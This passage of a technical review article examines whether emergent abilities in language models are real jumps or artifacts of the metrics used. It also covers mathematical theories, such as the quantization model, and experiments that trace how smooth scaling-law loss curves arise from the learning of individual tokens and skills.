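The computer scientist Boaz Barak explains why the conversion is hard in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory. He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps gradually higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Anyone who measured the height of the jumps could predict the success. However, many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require a model to get a series of steps right. People often can't list those steps until they have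 solved the problem, so they have no equivalent of the athlete's height to measure.

A model's intermediate steps on a multi-step problem may not improve gradually, even when they are visible. Wei and colleagues had already considered in 2022 whether all-or-nothing scoring explained the jumps on such problems, but objected that it could not explain why the quality of the intermediate steps also rose suddenly above chance.

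### Success rates too low for ordinary tests

Wei also argued that extending the flat part of the curve would not predict the rise, even if training models of every size in between showed that the rise was continuous. His argument holds only if the flat part is really flat. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, all four GPT-3 models got some right, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

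*Unlock Predictable Scaling from Emergent Abilities* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, a way to measure very low success rates. A model attempts the same question repeatedly until it answers correctly or reaches a limit of around 100,000 attempts. If it needs 5,000 attempts on average, its success rate is 1 in 5,000. In a task that involved naming films from strings of emoji, a model with 410 million parameters solved none of 41 questions with one attempt each, but solved 31 when allowed 10,000 attempts each.

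With rates this small in view, Hu and colleagues could fit a scaling law to task performance itself:

success rate = e^(−c·N^(−α))

N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants fitted to each task. The formula follows from the same reasoning as Schaeffer and colleagues' and still predicts exact success. Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on code and one on a mixture of code and text. They fitted curves for individual questions to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, then used the curves to forecast the success rate of a model with 2.4 billion.

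| Test | Training text | Actual success rate | Forecast | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programming problems) | Code | 5.990% | 5.987% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval | Code and text | 4.279% | 4.402% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding | Code and text | 0.346% | 0.352% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie | Code and text | 0.261% | 0.311% | 19% |

The abstract gives only the first of these results. All of them are respectable, but the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the one before it, so none of the forecasts extrapolated very far.

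The formula would have done well on GPT-3's three-digit addition. The two smaller models, the first of which has 6.7 billion parameters, scored 1% and 8%. From those scores, the formula forecasts 79% for the largest model, which scored 80%. Some of this accuracy is luck, because a true score anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5% rounds to 1%, and the forecast could then be anywhere from 71% to 87%. The calculation was also made with hindsight, on one task. Still, the most famous of the jumps looks fairly ordinary when plotted this way.

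Hu and colleagues also tested their models on four tasks that ask for deliberately odd patterns, which a model has to pick up from the examples in its prompt. Success rates rose smoothly, but faster than the formula allows, as if the exponent α increased with model size. They use the word "emergent" only for this kind of acceleration.

They also proved that requiring several correct steps cannot cause sudden jumps if each step follows the formula. Models soon master the easy steps, after which the hardest step limits them and improvement slows. The researchers suggest instead that a network contains more than one mechanism for a task, and that a mechanism which improves faster with scale eventually takes over. This explanation fits the curves better, but they fitted it to existing results and did not use it to predict new ones. If they are right, a forecaster could learn little about the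 later mechanism from measurements of the early one.

### Multiple-choice tests

Schaeffer and colleagues also reanalysed published BIG-bench results, reasoning that jumps reflecting changes in the models should appear under any sensible metric. For every combination of task, metric and model family, they divided the gap between the best and worst scores by the typical change from one model size to the next. This ratio was high under at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics. In Wei's hand-sorted list, more than 92% of the jumps occurred under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched from multiple-choice grade to the Brier score on tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped, the jumps disappeared.

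The 92% figure is striking only if a much smaller share of all BIG-bench scores used those two metrics. Berti and colleagues also object to the cutoff of 100 for a high value. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get a value of only 8.5, although most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump. The Brier result is better evidence because it comes from scoring the same model outputs differently.

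Opposing trends on easy and hard questions can also keep a benchmark score flat, even when the scoring isn't harsh. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks, using a continuous score similar to the Brier score. They sorted MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by how well the smaller models had done on them. As models grew, their performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, in a U shape, while their performance on the easiest rose, fell, and then rose steadily. These trends roughly cancelled out, so the overall score barely changed. It began to rise sharply at about the model size where performance on the easy questions began its second rise.

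One of the hard questions asks where heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The right answer is from cold to hot without external energy, and small models gave it an average probability of 0.18. They gave 0.29 to the option that would be right without the word "doesn't" in the question. A model that has learned some physics but still overlooks negation will do worse on this question than one that guesses.

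Part of the pattern may come from how the questions are sorted by difficulty. Suppose small models are only guessing, but guess more confidently as they grow. Even if they learned nothing, their scores would rise on the questions they happened to guess right, which are labeled easy, and fall on the rest.

Wu and Lo also used the pattern for forecasting. Using only models below the take-off point, they fitted separate curves to the easiest third and the hardest third of the questions, then averaged the two. The average predicted the rise on MMLU, which a standard S-shaped curve missed. However, they had identified the take-off point by eye and chosen the types of curve after seeing the pattern, so the method is still untested on jumps that have not yet been observed.

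### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

On Wu and Lo's continuous score, the jump on questions in Persian became a smooth rise, but performance on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply. Wei gives another example from BIG-bench, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, where the loss itself bends sharply. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises in the probability of the correct token, during training and from one model size to the next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps.

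Some of the evidence for real jumps is weaker than it looks. Wei and colleagues rescored three BIG-bench tasks with metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU, which compares runs of words in an output with those in a reference answer, and the jumps remained. But simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU is itself a sharp metric, partly because an output that shares no run of four words with the reference gets zero. A curve based on one training run per model size may also jump because of luck in the random starting weights.

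By contrast, Berti and colleagues describe a study in which Sun and Wang found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. The study covered two large collections of public models, one with 1,186 and the other with 4,569. But these collections mix many model families, and if each family jumps at a different size, as PaLM and GPT-3 did, the average will still look gradual.

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, not that language models cannot have such abilities. They established that a jump in an exact-match or multiple-choice score is not, on its own, evidence of an abrupt change in the model. Anyone who claims such a change should be able to show it on a continuous score, with enough questions to detect low success rates and enough model sizes to show the shape of the curve. Most of the evidence from 2022 did not meet this standard.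 Schaeffer and colleagues rescored only a few of the 137 abilities themselves, so it is unclear how many would still appear emergent after rescoring.

Their argument gives much less support to the forecasting claim. The formula needs the probability of the right token on a particular task, which the average loss does not give. It also assumes that errors are independent, which real errors are not. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist quoted by Quanta Magazine, noted that the paper doesn't explain how to predict when a metric will show an abrupt improvement, and concluded that the abilities are "still unpredictable" in that sense. Hu and colleagues have partly addressed this with forecasts for tasks on which small models sometimes succeed.

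A smooth benchmark curve also shows an average, but over questions rather than tokens. Hu and colleagues report success rates on two HumanEval problems. On one, the rate rose from 0.4% for a model with 30 million parameters to 80% for one with 1.5 billion. On the other, models with up to 200 million parameters never succeeded, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 0.8% of the time. With enough problems of varying difficulty, the average could rise smoothly even if models learned to solve each problem abruptly.

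## Mathematical models of how separate gains add up to a smooth curve

An average over many abrupt changes is often smooth, but this doesn't explain why loss follows a power law as models scale. A sum of sudden steps could equally produce a straight line or a curve that soon flattens. Several mathematical models give conditions under which separate gains add up to a power law, while others produce a power law without any separate gains.

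### The quantization model

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) supposes that predicting text depends on many separate pieces of knowledge and skill, which it calls quanta, after the packets of energy that Max Planck proposed in 1900. A quantum might be a single fact or the rule for continuing a numbered list. The model makes three assumptions.

- A network has either learned a quantum or not, and its loss depends only on which quanta it has learned.
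- Networks learn the most useful quanta first, so a larger network gets further down the same list.
- The share of predictions that use the kth quantum is proportional to k^(−(1+α)), where α is a positive constant.

The third assumption resembles Zipf's law, in which a few words make up much of any text and a great many others rarely occur.

In the simplest version, each token depends on exactly one quantum. The shares must add up to 1, so the kth quantum has the share

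p_k = k^(−(1+α)) / ζ(1+α)

where ζ(1+α) is the sum of k^(−(1+α)) over all k. Let b be the average loss on a token whose quantum the network lacks, and a the lower loss once it has learned the quantum. After the first n quanta, the average loss is a plus (b − a) times the combined share of all the quanta still missing:

L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

Replacing the sum with an integral gives

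L_n ≈ a + (b − a) × n^(−α) / (α × ζ(1+α))

This is a power law with a floor at a, the irreducible loss. Adding up the tail of the list lowers the exponent by one, so frequencies with an exponent of 1+α produce a loss with an exponent of α. The derivation assumes that a and b are the same for every quantum, but Michaud and colleagues found that a range of other assumptions also leads to exact or approximate power laws.

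For α = 0.5, ζ(1.5) is 2.612, and the formula gives these shares.

| Quanta learned | Share of use still unlearned | Share of the last quantum learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 10 | 24% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 7.7% | 0.038% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 0.0012% |
| 10,000 | 0.77% | 0.00004% |

The first few quanta would make visible steps in the loss, but the 10,000th would remove only 0.005% of the avoidable loss that remains. If lacking a quantum adds 3 to the loss on every token that needs it, learning the 10,000th lowers the average loss by about one millionth. A model could therefore gain an ability that matters a great deal to some users without visibly changing its loss curve.

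The pace depends heavily on α. With α = 0.5, a network has to learn four times as many quanta to halve the avoidable loss. With α = 0.083, the exponent Michaud and colleagues measured on Pythia, a family of open language models, it would need about 4,200 times as many. But their fit left out the irreducible loss. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the same data with the irreducible loss included and obtained an exponent nearly twice as large. At 0.16, halving the avoidable loss would take about 76 times as many quanta.

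### Separate exponents for model size and data

Michaud and colleagues connect the number of quanta to network size, which developers control, by assuming that each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C. A network with N parameters can then hold about N/C quanta, and its avoidable loss falls as N^(−α).

For data, they assume that a network needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it. In a training set of D tokens, the kth quantum comes up about D × p_k times, so the last quantum the network learns, the nth, satisfies D × p_n = τ. Solving for n gives n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(1+α)), and the avoidable loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). If a network sees each token only once, the number of training steps may limit learning, rather than the number of examples. The exponent is the same if the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

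With α = 0.5, the exponents are 0.5 for size and 0.33 for data. Going from 100 quanta to 10,000 takes 100 times as many parameters but 1,000 times as much data, because later quanta are rarer. If τ is 100, the network needs about 260,000 tokens to learn the 100th quantum and about 260 million to learn the 10,000th.

The model therefore predicts a data exponent that is always smaller than the size exponent and can be calculated from it. Most published fits don't match this prediction. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected Chinchilla fit has a size exponent of 0.348, which implies a data exponent of 0.258, but the fitted data exponent is 0.366. Muennighoff and colleagues found 0.353 for both. When Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on web text, the average exponents were 0.35 for size and 0.51 for data. The original 2022 Chinchilla exponents, 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data,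 are closest to the prediction, but they came from the faulty fit that Besiroglu and colleagues corrected.

Part of the conflict may lie in the Chinchilla formula, which treats size and data as separate sources of loss. In the quantization model, both limit a single number, the count of quanta learned. Xu and colleagues tested a formula that Michaud derived in 2026 from this idea, in which U is the number of unique tokens:

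L(N, U) = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

It has four fitted constants, one fewer than the Chinchilla formula, because a single α covers both model size and data. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with repeated text, its typical error in predicting losses for the largest data set was 0.015, about half the Chinchilla formula's. Their own formula, which adds a constant to this one, was more accurate still. The three formulas ranked in the same order on an independent set of training runs.

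These results are good evidence that model size and data limit the same thing. But the formula doesn't require that thing to be a count of discrete skills, and the models and data sets were small.

### A toy network and a small language model

Michaud and colleagues first checked that real networks could behave as the model describes when the data has the right structure. They built a task with 500 subtasks. The network receives 600 binary digits. Exactly one of the first 500 is a one, and its position determines which three of the last 100 digits matter. The network has to determine whether those three contain an odd number of ones. They made the subtask frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4, then varied the width of the network from 10 to 500 neurons and the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples.

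The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for more common subtasks. The average loss over all subtasks fell roughly as the theory predicts, with exponents of 0.4 for network size and 0.29 for data. The results for network size were noisier, possibly because the random starting weights affected which subtasks a network learned. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built in both the separate subtasks and the power law.

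They then looked for a similar power law in language. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model, with 19 million parameters, predicted correctly and confidently. For each token, they calculated how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. They then grouped tokens with similar patterns, on the theory that such tokens depend on the same part of the network. Many of the groups made sense, such as one containing tokens that continue a numerical sequence. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of 1.24, compared with the 1.083 implied by the measured loss exponent. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the expected figure but also with many others. Adding the floor that Barkeshli and colleagues recommend would raise the expected figure to about 1.16. The test also covered only what a very small model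 had already learned.

### Other theories with separate skills

Michaud and colleagues describe Marcus Hutter's 2021 theory of learning curves as arguably the closest predecessor of the quantization model. In Hutter's theory, data consists of discrete features, and a system learns each feature from a single example. The chance that it has not seen a feature of frequency p in D examples is (1 − p)^D. If the frequencies follow a power law, the expected error also follows a power law in D, with the same exponent as in the quantization model, α/(1+α). However, the error varies a great deal from one training set to the next, because rare features appear in some sets and not others by chance. The quantization model reduces this variation by requiring many examples of each quantum.

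Nam and colleagues (2024) proposed a simplified learner for the parity task that they could solve exactly. The strength of each skill is the product of two adjustable numbers. When both are close to zero, training barely changes either one, so the skill stays weak for a long time, then grows quickly and levels off. Training strengthens frequent skills sooner. The sum over skills is again a power law, although each skill follows a steep S-shaped curve instead of switching on at once. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* lists this work among three proofs that quanta with power-law frequencies can produce a power law in the loss. All three apply to artificial problems.

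In the quantization model, the power law in the loss comes from a power law in the data. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives one from the training process instead. It models a network as jumping between temporary solutions separated by barriers. Suppose the waiting time t at a barrier of height h grows as e^h, while the share of barriers higher than h falls as e^(−λh). The share of waiting times longer than t is then t^(−λ), a power law, even though both relationships are exponential. Progress still comes in steps, but their timing depends on how hard they are to find rather than on how often they are needed to predict the text.

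Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal (2023) assume that each piece of text uses several skills drawn at random from a large set. If the average loss is low, the model makes few errors overall, so only a small fraction of skills, or of combinations of skills, can still have many errors. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, summarise the result as showing that a fall in loss implies that single skills and groups of k skills improve at the same time.

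A thousand skills make about 41 billion sets of four, far too many for a training text to illustrate each one. A model that can handle most of them must be combining skills in ways that its training text did not show. The theory therefore gives some support to using the loss to estimate general capability. It does not support predictions about a particular ability, since even 0.1% of those sets is 41 million combinations in which a model could keep failing. The skills needed in real texts also aren't a random mix, since a chemistry question, for example, is more likely to need algebra than Welsh.

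### Theories without separate skills

Other theories treat learning as the gradual refinement of one complicated function. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan start from the idea that complicated-looking data may vary in only a few independent ways. Photographs of a rotating cup contain thousands of pixels, but one angle determines them all. Mathematicians call the set of possible inputs a data manifold and the number of independent directions its dimension, d.

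If a network divides this manifold into N small regions and fits a simple function within each, the width of a region shrinks as N^(−1/d). The error shrinks as a power of the width, so the loss falls as a power of N. Halving the width takes twice as many regions in one dimension and 256 times as many in eight, so a high dimension produces a small exponent. All the regions improve together, and no skill appears suddenly. Yasaman Bahri and colleagues extended the argument to dataset size.

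A related group of theories breaks the function being learned into components, much as a recording can be broken into frequencies. The stronger a component is, the fewer examples are needed to learn it. If the components' strengths follow a power law, the error usually does too. Michaud and colleagues note that their own model adds up error over quanta in the same way that one of these models, by Blake Bordelon and colleagues, adds it up over components.

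Bordelon's theory is mathematically exact, but it describes kernel methods, in which the features used to recognise patterns stay fixed during training, whereas language models learn new ones. The theory also uses squared error rather than the loss on predicted tokens. Theories of this kind are therefore better evidence that a power law can arise without discrete skills than that it arises this way in language models.

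*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* tries to combine the two kinds of theory using percolation theory, the study of how random links between points form connected clusters. The points form many separate clusters when links are scarce, and one giant cluster dominates when links are plentiful. In this model, a dataset with one dominant cluster behaves like a smooth manifold, while a dataset of many clusters with power-law sizes behaves like a list of quanta. Both kinds of dataset produce scaling laws, so whether learning is smooth or discrete may depend on the data.

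### Predicting the exponent from the text

All of these theories contain a constant that someone has to measure or assume. In the quantization model, the value of α usually comes from the same loss curve that the model is meant to explain. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* instead predicts the data exponent from two other measurements.

The first is how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them. It falls roughly as n^(−β), where β is unrelated to the β in the Chinchilla formula. In a text of D tokens, chance coincidences create background noise of about 1/√D. A network can detect a connection only where it is stronger than this noise, so the usable distance is

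n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

The second measurement is how quickly the uncertainty about the next token falls as a reader sees more of the preceding text. Above its floor, it falls as n^(−γ). If the network makes good use of all the context within reach, the avoidable loss is what remains at distance n*, which gives

avoidable loss ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

For a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. Ten times as much training text extends the usable context by a factor of 3.7 and removes about 35% of the avoidable loss. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. When the researchers trained transformers on samples of different sizes, the slopes agreed with both predictions within the margin of error. The loss curves for different context lengths also fell onto a single line after the researchers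 rescaled them using γ and β.

This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because no constant was adjusted to match the slope. The measurement of γ depends partly on training, since it uses the losses of trained models. However, models of different designs gave the same decay, and so did a program that only looks up phrases in the text.

The test covers only a small range. The usable context in these experiments was a few tens of tokens, whereas current models can read more than 100,000 tokens at a time and train on trillions. On Wikipedia, the connections between tokens weakened in two stages, and the prediction uses only the first. The theory also does not include model size.

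The theory concerns the average benefit of context, so it would hold whether or not models learn discrete skills. Learning to use a word twenty tokens back could involve thousands of small discoveries, such as matching a pronoun to a name or a closing quotation mark to an opening one.

### Power laws from data without power laws

If a power law in the data causes the power law in the loss, the loss should not follow a power law when the data has none. Barkeshli and colleagues tested this with random walks on a network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links. At each step, a walker is equally likely to move to any neighbouring point, and a small transformer learns to predict where it will go next. The researchers placed the links at random, so most points have a similar number of neighbours and the frequencies in the data don't follow a power law.

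The loss still followed power laws with a floor, and the average exponents were 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. When the researchers fitted an exponential curve instead, the squared error was about 7 times as large for model size and 24 times as large for data.

If the quanta in the quantization model were all equally common and each took τ examples to learn, the network would learn almost nothing until it had enough data and then learn nearly everything at once. A power law is less surprising if the task is to estimate a table of probabilities. Counting gives estimates that improve steadily with more examples, and the loss falls in proportion to 1/D.

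The experiment therefore shows that a power law in the loss need not come from a power law in the data. It doesn't show that power laws in language models arise in the same way. The exponent for model size was much larger than for language, and it fell as Barkeshli and colleagues made the data more like real text. It fell from 0.98 for text in which each token depends only on the one before to 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer transformer and 0.50 for text from a two-layer one. The data exponent hardly changed over the same series. The structure of language may still determine how steeply the loss falls, even if it isn't needed to produce a power law.

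### Independence and a fixed order

In the quantization model, quanta are independent and every network learns them in the same order. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a hierarchy, in which some quanta depend on others, might be more realistic.

Such dependence need not change the total curve. If a skill's prerequisites are all more common than the skill itself, the network learns them first anyway. The curve changes only when a common skill depends on a rare one. In the example with α = 0.5, suppose that the 50th quantum is useless until the network has learned the 5,000th. At that point, the quanta further down the list account for 1.08% of use, and the blocked quantum adds 0.11%. When the network learns the 5,000th, the avoidable loss suddenly drops by about 9%. A smooth loss curve is therefore some evidence that few common skills depend on rare ones. The curve can't show whether rare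 skills depend on each other, because their contributions are too small.

Liu and colleagues tested both assumptions on open models with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. They used simple tasks, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form, and chains of these tasks, such as doing that and then putting the result in capitals. The models mostly learned the components of a chain before the chain, which contradicts strict independence. Different models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean identical orders. The agreement disappeared when the researchers measured accuracy relative to each model's own best score. A shared order is a reasonable approximation, but how well it appears to hold depends on the choice of threshold.

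A new network design can also change the order. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two models with about 7 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI in *Olmo Hybrid*. Olmo 3 is a transformer, whose attention layers look directly at earlier tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces three-quarters of those layers with recurrent ones, which carry a running summary forward. Transformers are poor at step-by-step tracking, while recurrent networks are poor at exact recall. In theory, the combination can solve some problems related to running computer code that neither type of layer can solve alone.

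Olmo Hybrid reached the same loss on web text as Olmo 3 with 35% fewer tokens. It isn't obvious why an advantage on a few formal problems should help with ordinary web pages. Merrill and colleagues developed a theory in which a network that can express more tasks also learns unrelated ones more efficiently. Xu and colleagues note that this theory leads to the same scaling properties as the quantization model.

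Under the quantization model, this could happen if the new layers store some quanta in fewer parameters, which would free capacity for the next quanta on the list, whatever their subject. If every quantum took 35% fewer examples to learn, the network would reach any given loss with 35% less data. The exponent would stay the same, which is consistent with Hestness and colleagues' finding that better designs lower the line without changing its slope.

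But if a model's abilities depended only on how far it had got down a common list, two models with equal loss would have the same abilities. Olmo Hybrid needed 49% fewer tokens than Olmo 3 to reach the same MMLU score, a much larger saving than it showed on loss. At the end of pretraining, it scored 27.0 on mathematics against 23.3 for Olmo 3, but 17.1 on code against 19.6, even though the theoretical argument in its favour was about code. A further stage of training on selected data put it slightly ahead on code. The two designs seem to have learned partly different things, or the same things in a different order, which a count of quanta can't represent.

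### All-or-nothing learning and the total curve

Michaud and colleagues think their riskiest assumption is probably that what models learn is discrete. On most tokens, loss improves at several model sizes instead of dropping once. This could be because such tokens depend on many quanta, much as height depends on many genes, but they concede that a single smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

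The total loss cannot show whether a model learns each skill suddenly or gradually. Suppose that after m examples of a skill, a fraction f(m) of the avoidable loss on that skill remains. After D tokens, the total avoidable loss is proportional to the sum of p_k × f(D × p_k) over all skills. If the frequencies p_k follow the power law above, this sum is a constant times D^(−α/(1+α)). The function f affects only the constant, as long as f falls faster than m^(−α/(1+α)).

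The table shows the share of avoidable loss that remains under three learning rules, with α = 0.5.

| How the network learns a skill | 1,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, when the expected number of examples reaches one | 11% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| All at once, on first meeting an example (Hutter's rule) | 9.4% | 0.94% | 0.094% |
| Gradually, with 1/(1+m) of the loss left after m examples | 13% | 1.3% | 0.13% |

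Under every rule, the loss falls tenfold for each thousandfold increase in data. The rows differ by a constant factor, which researchers adjust when they fit a scaling law, so the loss curve would look the same whether skills arrived suddenly or improved a little with every example. Researchers have to follow individual tokens or skills through training to see the difference.

It is also unclear what the parts are. The sum has the same form if the parts are components of a smooth function instead of skills, and the random-walk experiment produced a power law without unequal parts. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) observes that one empirical phenomenon may admit "several incompatible idealizations". Scaling laws are a clear example, so their good fit supports neither the single-law view nor the many-gains view.

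Michaud and colleagues suggest that developers could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. In their model, a skill that comes up once every 10 million tokens and takes 100 examples to learn should appear after about a billion tokens. A forecaster would need both numbers for that skill and could not get either from the total loss curve.

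## Training experiments that follow single tokens and skills

Researchers study whether a network learns skills suddenly or gradually by saving copies of it, called checkpoints, throughout training and scoring each one on individual tokens or small tests of a single skill.

### A learning time for each token

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, did this on a large scale, with more than 110 training runs. They gave every token in a fixed validation text its own loss curve, so "church" in one sentence and "church" in another counted separately. In a typical curve, the loss stayed high for a while, dropped over a limited stretch of training and then levelled off. They fitted each one with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

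token loss at a = final loss + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))]

Here a is the position along the scale axis, such as the number of training steps, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Δ is the size of the drop in loss, and λ is its sharpness. The learning time, τ, is the midpoint of the drop, where the loss falls most steeply. For a token with a learning time of 20,000 steps and a sharpness of 0.5 per thousand steps, the middle 80% of the drop happens between about steps 15,600 and 24,400.

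The median drop was 0.815, which multiplies the probability of the right token by about 2.3, for example from 0.20 to 0.45. "Learning" a token therefore usually means predicting it noticeably better, rather than going from ignorance to certainty.

Models learned many tokens early in training and progressively fewer later, roughly following a power law. They tended to learn tokens from books, papers and general web pages first, then those from mathematics and factual knowledge, then those from reasoning, question answering and code. They learned common tokens before rare ones, and tokens predictable from a few preceding words before tokens that required a long context.

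### Rebuilding the total loss curve

The speed at which a token's loss falls traces a bump, or pulse, centred on its learning time. The average of all the pulses is the speed at which the total loss falls. To find out whether the timing of the pulses or their individual shapes mattered more, Wang and colleagues replaced every pulse with the average one, g, and kept only the learning times:

speed of fall at a ≈ ∫ p(τ) × g(a − τ) dτ

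The function p(τ) is the density of tokens with learning time τ. If twice as many tokens have learning times around step 10,000 as around step 50,000, the formula implies that the total loss falls about twice as fast at step 10,000.

They repeated the analysis along three axes. For data and model size, they compared separately trained models and defined a token's learning time as the amount of text or the model size at which its loss dropped most steeply.

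| Axis | Models | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 1.5 billion parameters | 300 billion tokens |
| Amount of data | 290 million parameters, 50 runs | 1 billion to 35 billion tokens |
| Model size | About 400 million to 6 billion parameters, 60 runs | 10 billion tokens |

The rebuilt curve closely matched the measured one on all three axes. In a further check on 19-million-parameter networks, it accounted for 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in the rate of decline, depending on the training text and the tokenizer.

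Part of this agreement is arithmetic, because if the sigmoids fit the individual curves, their average has to fit the total. A more informative result is that one shared pulse worked nearly as well as a million individual ones, which means that late-learned tokens don't have systematically larger or sharper drops than early ones. Across seven kinds of text, the median drop stayed within 5% of the overall figure and the median sharpness within 16%. The average pulse also had almost the same shape for each kind, but the method partly guarantees this, since fitted pulses can differ only in height and width.

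Fitting a sigmoid to a token's loss does not by itself show that the loss fell suddenly, because the fit will find a midpoint in any falling curve, including one that declines steadily or drops twice. Wang and colleagues present the sigmoid as a simple way to extract the main event from noisy data, and do not claim that tokens follow it exactly. They rejected the idea that each token's loss follows its own power law after looking at example curves. Directly comparing how well sudden and gradual curves fit the same tokens would provide stronger evidence.

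Their result also explains one power law by another, the power law in learning times, which itself needs explaining. Wang and colleagues suggest that language has levels of structure. If each level has *a* times as many patterns as the one below, and each pattern occurs 1/*q* times as often, the number of patterns with frequency *f* is proportional to *f*^(−log *a*/log *q*). For example, if *a* is 2 and *q* is 4, the exponent is −0.5. They didn't measure *a* or *q* in real text.

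The researchers did control difficulty in an artificial task, in which a small transformer evaluated arithmetic expressions with one to ten operations. When all lengths were equally common, the transformer learned short expressions first and the total loss fell in nearly a straight line, with no clear power law. The pulses still reproduced the loss curve, both in this case and when long expressions were made rarer. This supports the idea that the mixture of difficulties in the training data shapes the total curve.

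These networks are all small by current standards. The longest run trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and took about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute DeepMind used to train Chinchilla in 2022.

### Changing the training mix

If learning times determine the shape of the loss curve, changing them should change the curve. Wang and colleagues estimated learning times for a billion tokens from one run of a 290-million-parameter model. They ranked passages by the share of their tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Then they resumed training at step 2,000 with more of the highest-ranked passages and fewer of the lowest-ranked. The validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mix. In another version, they predicted how much each passage's loss would fall and kept adjusting the mix during training. The model reached the same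 losses about 1.12 times as fast over a run of 5 billion tokens.

The gains were much larger in the arithmetic task. The researchers moved 10 percentage points of the training mix to examples with learning times just after the point where training resumed, and the network reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast. The pulses kept about the same height but came earlier. Gains on real text were probably smaller because a passage mixes tokens with very different learning times, while an arithmetic example has only one answer to learn. Developers can't train a model on one token of a passage without also processing the text before it.

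The experiment shows that learning times contain information developers can use. It is weaker evidence that learning is sudden, because passages whose loss was about to fall gradually would also be good to train on.

### Several gains behind one token

A sigmoid has a single midpoint, but predicting a token may require several skills that a network learns at different times. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method called POLCA to separate these skills. Each training step moves the network's weights in some direction through a space with millions of dimensions. POLCA picks a few dozen directions in which the loss curves most strongly, then estimates how much of the change in each token's loss came from movement along each one. Tokens whose losses drop together along one direction probably depend on the same new skill.

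Kangaslahti and colleagues tried this on a network with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. To get the 6 in 127 + 238 = 365, for example, the network must add 2 and 3 and also carry 1 from the units. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, the groups matched digit positions but not carrying. In the group with the largest share of carries, 51% of the tokens involved one, compared with 97% in the best POLCA group. About 36% of the POLCA groups showed a breakthrough after the ordinary loss had levelled off, and none of the ordinary groups did.

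The comparison somewhat favours POLCA, because it forms separate groups for each direction and so has many more chances to produce a nearly pure one. Still, its second direction alone produced a group in which 90% of the tokens involved carrying. On a 40-million-parameter network trained on Wikipedia, POLCA found groups such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The researchers chose the labels for these groups partly by hand. The method also needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, which makes it hard to apply to large models.

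A smooth loss curve for a single token may average several abrupt gains, so it is poor evidence of gradual learning. However, the more ways researchers divide up the loss, the more likely they are to find some part that changes suddenly.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, avoided this problem by building tasks from known parts. In one experiment, a network learned 32 yes-or-no tasks, each combining a calculation unique to that task with one shared by all 32. On one of these tasks, the loss fell to about half a bit, stayed there for a while, and then collapsed when the network learned the shared calculation. The theory predicts half a bit because the task's own calculation determines the answer half the time and leaves yes and no equally likely the other half. In a simpler experiment with 64 separate tasks, the loss on each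 task dropped abruptly, but the drop in the weighted total was 22.6 times as broad as the median task's.

### The order in which skills appear

Minniti and colleagues also derive an approximate rule for the order of learning:

time to learn a skill ∝ difficulty / demand
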